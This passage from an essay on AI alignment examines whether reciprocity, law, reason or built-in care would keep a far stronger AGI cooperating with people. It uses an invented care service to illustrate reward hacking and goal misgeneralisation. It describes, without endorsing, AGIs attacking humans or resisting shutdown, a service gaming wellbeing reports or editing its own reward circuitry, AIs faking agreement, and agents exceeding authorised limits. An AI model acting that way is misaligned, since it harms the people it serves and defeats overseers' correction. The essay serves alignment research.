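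In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the objection to AI. He argues that reciprocity between people and AIs makes sense only while people can benefit AIs. It might work with an AI about as capable as a person, but far more capable AIs would have little to gain from cooperating with people, much as people seldom cooperate with ravens. AIs could still gain from cooperating with one another, and Hendrycks thinks they might do so and leave people out.

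The comparison with ravens is slightly unfair, because people and AGIs can talk to each other and so could agree on trades that people and ravens can't. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has pointed out that people could find plenty of uses for ants if they could explain the job to them. But communication removes only one obstacle to trade. An AGI would still have to want something that people can supply using fewer resources than it would need to supply it for itself.

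### What independence does to the sums

The repeated lending game shows how much depends on the AGI's alternatives. Keep the payoffs of 3 for cooperating and 5 for cheating, but let P be what the AGI gets in each later month if people never cooperate with it again. Cooperation then pays only if the discount factor δ, the measure of its patience, satisfies

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − P)

| What the AGI gets alone (P) | Discount factor needed | Average months the relationship must last |
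|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 or more | None is enough | None is enough |

The last column treats δ as the probability that the relationship continues for another month.

An AGI might easily be patient enough to meet a requirement of 0.95, since it doesn't age. The same patience would protect people if cheating brought 50 instead of 5 but P stayed at 1, because cooperation would then need a discount factor of only 47/49, or about 0.96. But patience doesn't help once the AGI can get 3 or more by itself, because it then loses nothing when people stop cooperating. An AGI that can manage alone is therefore a bigger problem than a large reward for cheating.

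Cooperation may also break down before P reaches 3. In a repeated game, a known last round undermines cooperation in earlier rounds, so an AGI that could predict when it would stop needing people would have less reason to cooperate before then. People could make the same prediction and might try to shut the AGI down while they still could.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a game played only once. It defines Δ as the AGI's expected value from confronting people minus its expected value from peace. When Δ is zero or more, the only equilibrium is conflict. When Δ is below zero, peace is an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because each side may strike first if it doesn't trust the other. So people need the AGI both to gain from peace and to believe that they want peace.

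### Trade under law

The first reply is that a capable AGI could still have much to gain from people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that trade could remain valuable to both sides for much longer than many expect, provided the law lets AGIs take part in it.

At present an AI system is a company's property. If an AGI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to replace the AGI, which has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the lending game's payoffs multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack.

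Salib and Goldstein consider a right not to be shut down a fragile solution. It works like a transfer from people to AIs. If people gain 5,000 from a one-sided attack and share 1,500 of it, the AI gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack brings people only 3,999, they cannot give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AI might also doubt that people would go on honouring a right that requires them to give up so much.

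Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and the price is 3. Without enforcement, the buyer does better to take the goods and not pay, and the seller does better to take the money and not deliver, so they make no deal and get 1 each. If a court will make whoever breaks the contract pay damages, each gets 3 from performing and only 2 if either breaks it. Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AGI might cure a cancer in return for computing power. Over many such deals, both sides would come to gain more from peace than from attacking. The AGI would also have property to lose, so fines could deter it.

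This is a serious reply for AGIs roughly as capable as people. For much stronger ones, Salib and Goldstein offer the example of small cleaner fish, which swim safely into the mouths of predators to eat the debris on their teeth. The predator spares them because it benefits from the cleaning. But an AGI, unlike the predator, could probably build something to replace the help it gets.

They also appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AGI could do an hour of a carer's work in one minute. It gains by paying her to do the work and spending that minute on research, as long as the research is worth more to it than her pay.

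But the principle only compares trade with leaving each other alone, and a far stronger agent could also take the other's resources. If the electricity and land that support the carer for an hour could run the AGI for two minutes, it would gain more by taking them than by hiring her. The law would forbid this, but then her safety would depend on the AGI obeying the law rather than on its gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that no court could enforce a promise by people and AIs not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

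People whose labour had become worthless might still live on income from land or shares. Ana, who has no labour to sell, could do the same if she owned any. But a strong AGI would have to respect her ownership, and the objection is that it might not.

Some experts worry that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to shut them down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts routinely balance conflicting human rights, so a legal system with AI rights could include a shutdown procedure at least as safe and feasible as the procedure in a system without them. This seems right in principle, since the law already lets police detain dangerous people, but the procedure helps only while people are still able to shut the AIs down.

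### Other AIs as witnesses

The second reply does not require people to be useful to the AGI. If an AGI gained a great deal from dealing with other AIs, and those AIs refused to deal with anyone who mistreated people, it would have a selfish reason to look after Ana even though she could never return the help. In the earlier condition for cooperation through reputation, q > c/b, c would be the cost of looking after Ana, b the benefit the AGI gets from other AIs, and q the probability that they know how it behaved. If AIs shared records, q could be very high.

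It is difficult to explain why other AIs would care how an AGI treats humans. One possible reason is that an agent's treatment of the weak shows how it will act when it doesn't expect to be punished. An AGI that broke its promises to Ana as soon as she couldn't object might do the same to a weaker AI. Most AIs could also expect to have a more capable successor eventually, so they might prefer a norm that the strong protect the weak.

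Human history weakens the argument that an AGI would treat humans well to protect its reputation with other AIs. Slave traders could have excellent reputations for paying their debts to one another, and a factory farmer's customers don't usually suspect him of planning to mistreat them too. People are good at telling whose mistreatment would damage a reputation, and AIs could be better at it. The argument also requires several AIs of comparable strength, because a single dominant AGI would not need anyone's good opinion.

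An AGI might acquire a general habit of cooperation and apply it to everyone. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity need not involve calculation, since it can be a cultural expectation, an inherited disposition or a learned habit. Many people return a stranger's lost wallet without considering whether they will meet again. But an AGI could examine its habits and drop the ones that no longer benefited it, unless it valued cooperating with people as an end in itself.

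Hendrycks sees more promise in institutions where cooperators band together to stop others from exploiting them. Such an alliance might include AIs and restrain any AI that threatened people. But its members would need some reason to protect people, so the alliance could enforce a concern for people but might not create it.

### Whether reason requires it

Perhaps an AGI would have to respect people simply because it can reason. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that every agent who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradicting itself, accept a principle close to the Golden Rule. He called it the principle of generic consistency, and it requires agents to act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes using the argument to keep AGIs from threatening humanity. These are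 the main steps in his outline, with the numbers of the fuller version he is summarising:

| Step | The agent must accept | The care service as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I act voluntarily for some purpose | It books a nurse to keep Ana well |
| 2 | That purpose is good, by my own definition | It treats Ana's health as worth pursuing |
| 3 | I can't act at all without freedom and well-being | It can't book anyone if it has no power or no control over its actions |
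| 4 | My freedom and well-being are necessary goods | It must value them whatever its purpose is |
| 5 | I have a right to them | Others ought not to take them away |
| 9 | Other agents have a right to theirs | Ana has a right to her freedom and well-being |
| 13 | Every agent has this right | So do Ben and everyone else |

Kornai compares Gewirth's argument with mathematical results such as the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, which limits every possible AGI whatever its goals. He was not asking for a complete morality, but if the argument were equally certain, it would apply even to an AGI that had discarded everything else its makers taught it.

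Many critics object to step 5. The service needs electricity, so it has a reason to want nobody to cut it off. But wanting this doesn't commit it to thinking that others ought to refrain. It could simply guard the power supply. The stronger an agent is, the less it needs others to recognise its rights, so this argument faces the same problem of inequality that undermines ordinary reciprocity. Gewirth's defenders reply that an agent can't regard something as necessary to everything it does and be indifferent to whether others may take it away. That shows that the agent must oppose interference, but not that it must claim a right.

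The move from step 5 to step 9 is somewhat safer. If the service has its right because it is an agent, then consistency requires it to grant Ana the same right. An amoralist, who claims rights only for itself, would have to base its claim on something else, such as superior intelligence. Gewirth holds that this fails because an agent needs freedom simply by being an agent, however intelligent it is.

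Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, report that David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised the logician's version of the argument in a theorem prover, a program that checks each inference mechanically. Such a check can rule out errors in the logic, but it can't show that an agent has to accept the premises, including whatever premise supports step 5.

Even if the proof were flawless, an AGI could still deny Ana's rights and cut off her insulin, though it would be contradicting itself. Kornai's comparison with squaring the circle therefore doesn't quite hold, because squaring the circle is impossible. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is fairly mild and that people live with it all the time. He also asks what would stop an AGI from deciding that humans don't qualify as agents, just as people have often declared their enemies subhuman.

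Kornai and colleagues add that AGIs' alignment with human values may fade as they develop, but that their rationality can only increase, because more rational systems will outcompete the others. Competition favours systems that achieve their goals, but it is much less clear that it favours systems with consistent ethics. An AGI could be brilliant at acquiring resources and never apply its logic to what it owes people. Hume thought reason could only serve the passions, and Kornai and colleagues don't yet know how to build a system in which a moral proof could overrule its other motives.

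Even if reason can discover moral truths, Hendrycks would want two more assurances before relying on it to make AIs moral: that those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and that AIs will choose to act on them. He gives the example of an AI that concludes by reasoning that it should maximise pleasure, and so replaces people with machines that can experience more of it. Gewirth's principle would be much better for people than maximising pleasure, because it gives each agent rights, but it does not ensure that AIs will choose to act on it.

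The argument is also awkward for designers, because a service persuaded by step 5 would believe that it had a right not to be switched off. Kornai expects the principle to yield little more than a duty to do no harm, and an AGI that never sent Ana a nurse might still satisfy that duty.

### Concern that asks for nothing back

The remaining reply accepts the objection and holds that an AGI would look after people because it cared about them, whether or not they could do anything for it. *How to Teach a Computer to Love*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a version based on the Golden Rule. It uses the Ring of Gyges from Plato's *Republic*, which makes its wearer invisible so that he can do wrong without being found out, to test what would keep an agent decent if nobody could stop it.

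According to the post, wanting a good public image would not be enough to make a far stronger AGI reciprocate, because a sufficiently powerful agent could brainwash humanity into worshipping it. The AGI should instead hold the Golden Rule as a final value, one it wants for its own sake. It would want to avoid being the sort of agent most people would object to having in charge of the world. It could also weaken any competing desires, which people find hard to do. To make the value more secure, it would adopt everyone's general goals of surviving and becoming more capable, and unconditionally give "compassionate support for people's basic needs".

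The post helps to reveal a loophole in this wording. If most people's objections set the standard, an AGI could meet it by changing what people object to. Designers would have to base the standard on what people would object to without manipulation, which brings back the problem of judging whose wishes are their own. The unconditional support is more promising because Ana's need for insulin doesn't change with her opinion of the AGI. The post admits it has no complete answer to alignment and leaves most of the implementation to the reader.

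Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had long said that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he named an exception, a baby that controls its mother. He proposed giving AIs something like "maternal instincts", so that they would still care about people after becoming more powerful, but acknowledged that he didn't know how to do it technically.

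The strong sometimes help those who can't repay them. Most mothers, for example, look after their newborns, who can't trade or retaliate. But evolution produced maternal care largely because children carry their parents' genes, and Hendrycks points out that people have no such kinship with AIs. His point doesn't rule out building similar care into an AI, because designers can add a trait without waiting for evolution to favour it. But it does suggest that competition between AIs wouldn't preserve that care.

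The comparison's second weakness is that Ana is an adult. Mothers make decisions for their babies, and an AGI with the same attitude might give Ana the insulin she refuses. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and said she would rather have AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Parents also expect their children to grow up and manage without them. People would never catch up with the AGI, so it would have to respect their choices while they still depended on it.

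### Giving people power or offering them as partners

A 2026 proposal tries to address that worry by making people's power to act the AGI's goal. The AGI would succeed when people became more able to run their own affairs, and it would treat their growing dependence on it as a failure. It would eventually withdraw, once it judged that communities could settle their own disputes and manage shared resources, as the economist Elinor Ostrom found that many do.

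This is attractive for Ben, because the service might teach him to cook instead of delivering his meals, which would help meet his need for competence. But Ana can't learn to make insulin, and a service that judged its success by its own withdrawal might leave too soon. Increasing one person's power to act can also reduce another's. For example, giving a bullying relative more control over Ana's affairs would leave her with less. The proposal assumes that the AGI already wants people to flourish and can tell help from interference. Although the proposal is called reciprocity, people give the AGI nothing in return.

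Other writers want people to offer cooperation first. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) asks the reader to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers order it to share their values or be destroyed. She would react with mistrust, and she thinks an AI under the same threat would have an incentive to fake agreement. She proposes a "synthetic social contract", under which people and AIs would cooperate because both sides benefit.

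She may be right that threats encourage deception. But she also argues that people can't indefinitely control systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are. People who couldn't enforce orders couldn't enforce her contract either, so it would hold only as long as the AGI gained from it or wanted to keep its word.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) compare a developing AGI to a child. They suggest guiding it strongly at first, then gradually letting it make more of its own decisions as it shows it can cooperate. They concede that once AGIs surpass people, people can no longer enforce an equilibrium.

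Mossakowski and Grass therefore look for stability in motives other than self-interest. In a Berge equilibrium, each player chooses what is best for the others. In the lending game, this rule makes both sides lend, even if the AGI could get 10 by going alone, because lending always gives the other party more. They acknowledge that each side must know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to help, and be able to detect and punish betrayal. They say that current AI development meets none of these conditions. They also consider agents who prefer to do what they think is right, however much they lose by it, which requires an AGI to develop suitable norms of its own.

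They hope that people can encourage this by being surprising. An AGI might value human creativity, empathy and unpredictability because it couldn't easily produce them itself. Relying on this is risky because AI may come to reproduce much of what now seems distinctive about people. Interest is also weak protection. People find pandas fascinating and keep some in zoos. An AGI could satisfy its curiosity with a few thousand people, and Ana, who is tired and ill, might not be surprising enough to be included.

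Both proposals could still be worth trying while AGIs and people have something to offer each other. Fair treatment might avoid a conflict that neither side wants, and people would give up little by offering it if they keep their safeguards. But neither proposal gives an AGI that no longer needs people a reason to care about them.

### Reciprocity as a final value

Reciprocity was attractive because it was supposed to make even selfish agents cooperate, so that people wouldn't have to get an AGI's motives right. It loses much of that appeal if designers have to build it in as a final value, because it then has to survive training and competition like any other. Hendrycks fears that developers who build altruistic AIs will lose out to developers whose AIs have weaker scruples. An AGI that pays for Ana's care out of kindness would be at some disadvantage against one that doesn't.

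Designers would also have to choose which parts of reciprocity to build in. Paying back benefits would be a poor choice by itself, because even if an AGI felt indebted to humanity for creating it, it could decide that it had repaid the debt, or that it owed nothing to people who had made it a servant. Retaliation would be worse. It deters cheats among equals, but an AGI that no longer depended on anyone's cooperation would have little need to punish Ben for faking a fall, and could do him enormous harm.

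Other parts of reciprocity are worth keeping. An AGI could keep its promises even to people who have no way to hold it to them, so that Ana could plan her week around a nurse's visit. It could use the Golden Rule to check whether it was favouring clients whose relatives complain loudly. It could also accept help it didn't need. When Ben offers to test the booking system, the service might be able to do the job itself in a second, but letting him do it and thanking him would give him something to be good at.

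Reciprocity would still work among people, who remain roughly equal to one another. Ben can collect a neighbour's prescriptions, and the neighbour can invite him to lunch. The AGI could leave those arrangements to them and step in when someone like Ana has nothing to exchange, helping her because she needs insulin.

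## Whether the values hold in new situations

An AGI that helps Ana because she needs insulin must keep doing so in situations its designers never tried. They can train and test it in only a limited number of situations, and a capable system will keep encountering new ones.

Suppose the designers of the care service reward it whenever clients report a smaller total shortfall. This may be the wrong thing to reward. Even if it is the right thing, the service may have learned something else that earned the same reward. A service that learned the right value may still lose it later.

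### When the reward is a report

The reward depends on what Ben reports, and his report is easier to change than his loneliness. In an invented example, a carer's lunch with him takes two hours and lowers his reported shortfall in company by 3. A call just after his favourite programme to ask if he is "managing all right" takes two minutes and lowers the reported shortfall by 2. The call earns 40 times as much reward per hour, so a service that learns from its reward will make more calls and arrange fewer lunches.

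Ben's level of company is 2 and his set point is 6. If the service can revise set points, it can also eliminate his shortfall by lowering his set point to 2. If the designers count a missing answer as zero shortfall, it can leave him off the monthly survey. Bounded goals don't prevent this, because the service can fake a shortfall of zero more easily than it can achieve one.

Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a system gets a high score in ways its designers didn't want. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who proposed the sympathy and approval rewards for brain-like AGI, points out that better reward signals don't remove the problem. If the reward depends partly on people's signs of distress and happiness, an AI can score higher by forcing people to show more happiness, or by altering them so that they do. He invites readers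 to write down any formula for supporting human well-being and promises to explain how a system could game it.

If a sedative left Ben indifferent to company, even an honest report would improve. Recording his autonomy and competence as well makes sedating him less rewarding, because he would lose both. But each extra need recorded also gives the service another number to manipulate.

Suppose the designers get the reward right, perhaps because a nurse who is very hard to fool checks every client. Nearly all the clients in training thanked the service when it helped them, so "reduce shortfalls" and "earn thanks" brought the same reward, and the service could have learned either. If it learned to earn thanks, it will neglect Ana once she is too ill to speak. This is called goal misgeneralisation, learning a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended goal in new ones. To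 prevent it, the designers needed some clients in training who got help and never said thank you. More accurate checks by the nurse wouldn't have prevented it, since both goals earned the same reward.

A service that learned the right value can also drift away from it. After a few years it might start to count an evening someone spends with its own chat program as company, or find a way to edit the part of its software that registers shortfalls. Its behaviour during training might have shown no sign of either.

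All of these failures look much the same to Ben, who stops getting visits, but a better score would fix only the gaming. Goal misgeneralisation requires more varied training cases, and later changes require limits on how the system learns and alters itself.

### Values and surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn a value or only a surface feature that happens to go with it. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and by coincidence these are all family doctors. An assistant that learned what the patient cares about would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learned only the specialty would keep recommending family doctors, including brusque ones.

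Each problem in the benchmark describes a user choosing between AI agents that differ in both a value and a surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. After reading 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the model has to predict which agent the user will choose when the language styles are swapped.

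The values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as doing good and correcting past wrongs, and five of Schwartz's social values, such as benevolence and tradition. GPT-4o suggested the surface features, and people rated how shallow each feature was. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta 12,000 questions each and got 104,725 usable answers.

| Instructions to the model | Predictions that followed the value |
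|---|---|
| Standard | 30% |
| Reason step by step first | 25% |
| Go by the deeper value | 33% |

Under the standard instructions, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made no real difference. Size alone didn't help either, since larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. The models followed tradition more often than any other value, but only 51% of the time.

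The 30% figure is not as bad as it sounds, because both explanations fit the examples perfectly and some users do care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that matches the value isn't always reasonable, and they describe the perfect overlap between values and features as a worst case. There is also no comparable human score. People predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of 200 trials, but the researchers had first told them which value the user preferred.

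The 33% score is harder to excuse, because those models were instructed to go by the value. They did well when the researchers told them which value each option represented, so they seem to have had trouble working out the value from examples. The models are also old now, and they only read the examples in a prompt, whereas training would have changed the models themselves.

A care service could make the same mistake with Ben. Suppose he has accepted visits only from carers who let him do the cooking, and those carers happened to come in the morning. The service might conclude that he prefers mornings and send a morning carer who takes over his kitchen. It could avoid this by asking him why he liked the earlier visits, which would be quicker than inferring his reasons from another forty refusals.

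### Moral training in small games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained moral behaviour directly into Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, by having it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of their rewards penalised it for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

That penalty captures only part of reciprocity. It punishes betrayal but doesn't require retaliation, so a model can avoid it either by always cooperating or by playing tit for tat, and the penalty doesn't determine which strategy the model learns. A designer who wanted a forgiving care service would have to specify that in some other way.

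Some of the moral behaviour carried over to four other games, but it failed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the two actions. A model that had learned not to betray a cooperator should have coped with new labels, so it had probably learned in part to favour a particular word, which is a very small-scale case of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers also used moral rewards to train a model out of a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. This is encouraging, though it suggests that later training with selfish rewards could undo a moral strategy too.

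*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were so similar, and the training so long, that the results can't show that the model generalises. It adds that rewarding only the final action leaves the model's reasons unclear. Both points seem fair. A model that plays five games of this kind well may still choose badly when deciding who should get the day's last nursing visit.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tried a larger leap, from the prisoner's dilemma to short stories. In one, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits. The model picks one of four actions, each with ratings from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults, so lower scores are better. Singh then added instructions telling the model to adopt a persona at odds with its training, using five kinds of persona. These are the results for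 a version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, on 30 stories:

| Reward in training | Score without attack | Average rise under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.048 | 0.162 |
| Game payoffs only | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| Payoffs plus moral rewards for actions | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Payoffs plus rewards for moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Moral training on a simple game made the model much harder to corrupt in stories about medicine and money. In a further experiment with 205 stories, Singh exposed models to hostile personas during training. Moral rewards made the models more resistant but random rewards didn't, which suggests that the resistance came from the moral content of the rewards.

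The gains were incomplete, however, because one kind of persona still had a clear effect on the trained models. The results were similar but less certain for a 9-billion-parameter model, and too noisy to support a conclusion for a model from another family. Moral training also lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard test of moral judgement from 78% to 66.5%, or 23 fewer correct answers out of 200. Designers would have to find out why before putting such a model in charge of Ana's care, since a model can be consistent in its judgements and still judge poorly. The study is also a single author's preprint, and its ratings of the actions reflect one group's moral views.

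### Helping when it costs more

An agent can also do the right thing for a reason that won't last. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) compares two people who volunteer at a charity, one of them to impress a date. An observer could tell them apart by having the date leave or making the shifts longer, then seeing who keeps volunteering.

A simulated version has two agents. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it. The short one can reach only the shrubs, often fumbles, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't see colours, so it has to notice which fruit the short agent is trying to pick, fetch it and drop it. A desert between the red and yellow fruit makes helping a greater sacrifice, because the tall agent can't eat while it crosses.

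The tall agent's reward was its own reward from eating minus a penalty for getting too far ahead:

reward = own reward − β × max(0, own recent reward − partner's recent reward)

If the tall agent's recent reward is 10 and its partner's is 4, the gap of 6 produces a penalty of 4.5 when β is 0.75 and 1.5 when β is 0.25. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts up to 15 squares wide, then tested them on widths from 0 to 20, including some not used in training.

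As the desert grew and helping became harder, the agent with the highest β continued to help the most, while the one with the lowest stopped altogether. But Mao and colleagues warn that this doesn't yet show that one agent was more moral than another, because they didn't make the necessary comparison with a morally neutral task. The persistent agent may just be slow to change its habits. They think the agents would probably behave the same way even if the short agent were gone. A care service with this problem might keep sending lunches to Ben's flat while he was in hospital.

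The penalty is also flawed as a model of care because it depends on the gap between the agents. The tall agent could reduce it by eating less, which would help nobody. A reward based on the partner's shortfall would avoid that.

### What small games can show about an AGI

A small game can show that a training method doesn't work as its designers expected, as the swapped labels did. It also lets researchers compare rewards easily and change one thing at a time, which nobody could do with a real care service. Failures don't always carry over to larger systems, since a model with a better grasp of language might have coped with the swap, but designers can still learn from them what to test for.

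Success in a game is much weaker evidence about an AGI. The fruit-picking agent couldn't edit its partner's reward, persuade its partner to want less fruit, or work out that it was being tested, but an AGI might do all three. The games' rules also define what counts as helping, whereas much of the difficulty with Ben is finding out what would help him. Better evidence about an AGI's values would therefore come from tests in which the system has both the means and a reason to cheat.

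### Putting the values in writing

Another approach is to describe the values in ordinary language and train the model on the description. Anthropic calls its version constitutional AI. In the original method, a model compares possible answers against a list of principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings in training.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu et al., 2023) tested whether models could learn to be harmless from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms, so the researchers saw value in both general and specific principles.

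The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its largest models were far weaker than current ones. A model's statements about wanting power are also limited evidence of what it would do with power. Although Ana and Ben are both part of humanity, the principle doesn't determine which of them should get the nurse.

Developers have since written much longer documents. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 runs to about 22,000 words, according to Roger Dearnaley's *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), and gives reasons for many of its decisions. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and the results help train later models.

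OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is closer to a rulebook. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), by a member of OpenAI's alignment team writing in a personal capacity, describes it as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority, whereas Anthropic's document is more an account of what makes Claude what it is.

Explanations should help with cases that the rules don't cover. Dearnaley expects a very capable system to ask whether its principles follow an underlying logic it can extend or are just a list, and if so, how much of the list is negotiable. A needs-based morality has an advantage because many of its rules can be explained by one idea, that serious harm to a person is worth preventing.

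*Beyond Preferences* (2026) argues that a constitution needs both general principles and contextual ones, which apply to particular kinds of situation and should rest on people's reasons. Its method, Grounded Constitutional AI, collects both people's general statements about values and their reasons for preferring one answer to another. It then keeps the principles that best predict people's preferences or lie closest to a consensus. The method would suit a care service, whose clients know much that its designers don't. It could also reduce the problem in the benchmark of deep values, since models that struggle to infer a value from someone's choices might do better with the person's explanation. But a consensus of clients could still overlook someone like Ana if few others are as ill as she is.

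### How far written values carry

The evidence so far is mixed. Dearnaley describes work by Sharan Maiya and colleagues, who defined a personality with a list of statements such as "I prioritize the good of humanity over my own interests." They trained models to display it by default and found the models hard to shift to other personalities. That is a good sign for stability, but a model with a consistent personality in conversation may not make good decisions when acting alone.

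Dearnaley also reports that he and other researchers have found it quite easy to talk Claude out of its uncertainty about whether it is conscious, a question Claude's constitution leaves open. If clients could as easily change how a care service judges need, the most persuasive clients would get the most visits.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish principles for their models, and in 2026 both disclosed that, during tests, some of their most capable agents had exceeded what the companies had authorised. Training on written values has not yet been enough to keep capable agents within their limits. The principles may still have had some effect, since nobody knows what the same agents would have done without them.

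A contributor to *Claude’s new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks that giving a system complicated values removes a useful warning sign. If a machine's only aim is to follow instructions, any failure to cooperate shows that something has gone wrong. But if the care service has a morality and refuses to cancel Ana's visit, its managers can't be sure whether it has noticed a danger they missed or started to resist control.

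This is a drawback of giving a machine values of its own, and probably the best practical argument for plain obedience while people are still learning to test such systems. The drawback would be smaller if the service could tell the managers why it thinks cancelling is a mistake, but then had to cancel unless they changed their minds. Any attempt to prevent the cancellation would again be a clear warning sign. However, Ana would lose her visit whenever the managers were wrong and wouldn't listen.

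### Whether a short text can capture human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In his example, you want a genie to get your mother out of a building, so you wish for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The genie could blow up the building and send her flying. Specifying that she must be alive rules out that result but leaves many other terrible ones. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could cover all the judgements a person would make, but thinks it would be very long, because people value many things and those values don't reduce to happiness or reproductive success.

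This is a serious objection to any design that treats a list of needs as complete. None of the usual lists mentions Ben's photograph albums. If the service threw them out to make room for a safer bed, his shortfalls might all go down. Adding items to the list only covers cases that somebody has already thought of. If designers added "keepsakes", the service might still get rid of his late wife's roses because they made the path slippery.

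Dearnaley replies that the text no longer has to contain the whole morality, because a language model trained on tens of trillions of words already understands human morality in great detail, including many cultures' versions of it. The designers only have to write what he calls a "verbal pointer", a short text that picks out the right part of this knowledge. Even the instruction to be as harmless and ethical as possible worked surprisingly well in Anthropic's early research. On this view, nobody has to mention the albums, because the model's training data includes thousands of stories in which people treasure old photographs.

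The reply does not refute Yudkowsky's claim about complexity, and Dearnaley agrees that an aligned AI must understand at least an entire human morality. But the model can now supply the detail instead of its designers. This helps a great deal with a care service, whose designers could explain what a need is and how needs differ from satisfiers, and leave the model to fill in the rest. They would still have to avoid making the list of needs its only goal, because a service whose reward counted only shortfalls would throw out Ben's albums even if it knew exactly what they meant to him.

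Human writing can also point a model to the wrong values, because it contains many conflicting moralities and a lot of fiction. Dearnaley warns that when a constitution contradicts itself, or relies on ideas that conflict with other things the model knows, a capable model will eventually notice and have some freedom in how to resolve the conflict. A needs-based constitution that told the service both to prevent serious harm and to respect autonomy would have this problem when Ana refused her insulin. To avoid it, the constitution would have to state that a competent adult's refusal stands, and explain why.

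Understanding a morality is also different from acting on it. Con artists, for example, often understand their victims' values very well. Dearnaley doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks a model trained on human writing also picks up human selfishness, that training by trial and error tends to produce ruthless maximisers, and that the hard part is creating an environment that trains the right behaviour. His argument mostly addresses the worry that people can't state their values, and does much less to show that a machine will adopt them.

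### Fixing desires early or continuing to shape them

Designers also have to decide how long the text or reward they choose should keep shaping the system. Byrnes separates two kinds of learning in a brain-like AGI. The first changes what the agent knows about the world, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The second changes what the agent wants, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The longer the second kind continues, the more closely the agent's desires match its reward, including the reward's flaws.

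The flaw in the care service was that its reward depended on reports. After a month of training, the service might want something like Ben's welfare, because lunches and good reports have gone together. After ten years, it may have discovered the telephone call and want only good reports. An obvious response is to stop changing its desires after the first month but let it keep learning about the world, since it could achieve little otherwise.

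Stopping early is also risky, because the service's desires would depend on which clients and events it met first. It would also have to extend its idea of welfare to cases that its early training never covered, such as a client who wants to spend most of the day in virtual reality. Byrnes offers no solution and thinks designers may have to choose which risk to accept. A system could also have both problems, for example if a month was long enough for it to learn to flatter clients but too short for it to learn what loneliness is.

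*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes an extreme version of stopping early. Researchers would find the concept of human flourishing inside the AGI, turn it into a very strong desire, and prevent that desire from fading. Byrnes thinks the AGI would not then trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. He compares it to someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person won't feel better by deciding that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A commentator objects that people fool themselves in this way all the time.

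It is also hard for researchers to know whether they have found the right concept. The pattern they identify might stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing" in a video. In the care service, it might stand for the column headed "needs" in Ben's record, and the service could then keep that column tidy without meeting his needs. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since he proposed it.

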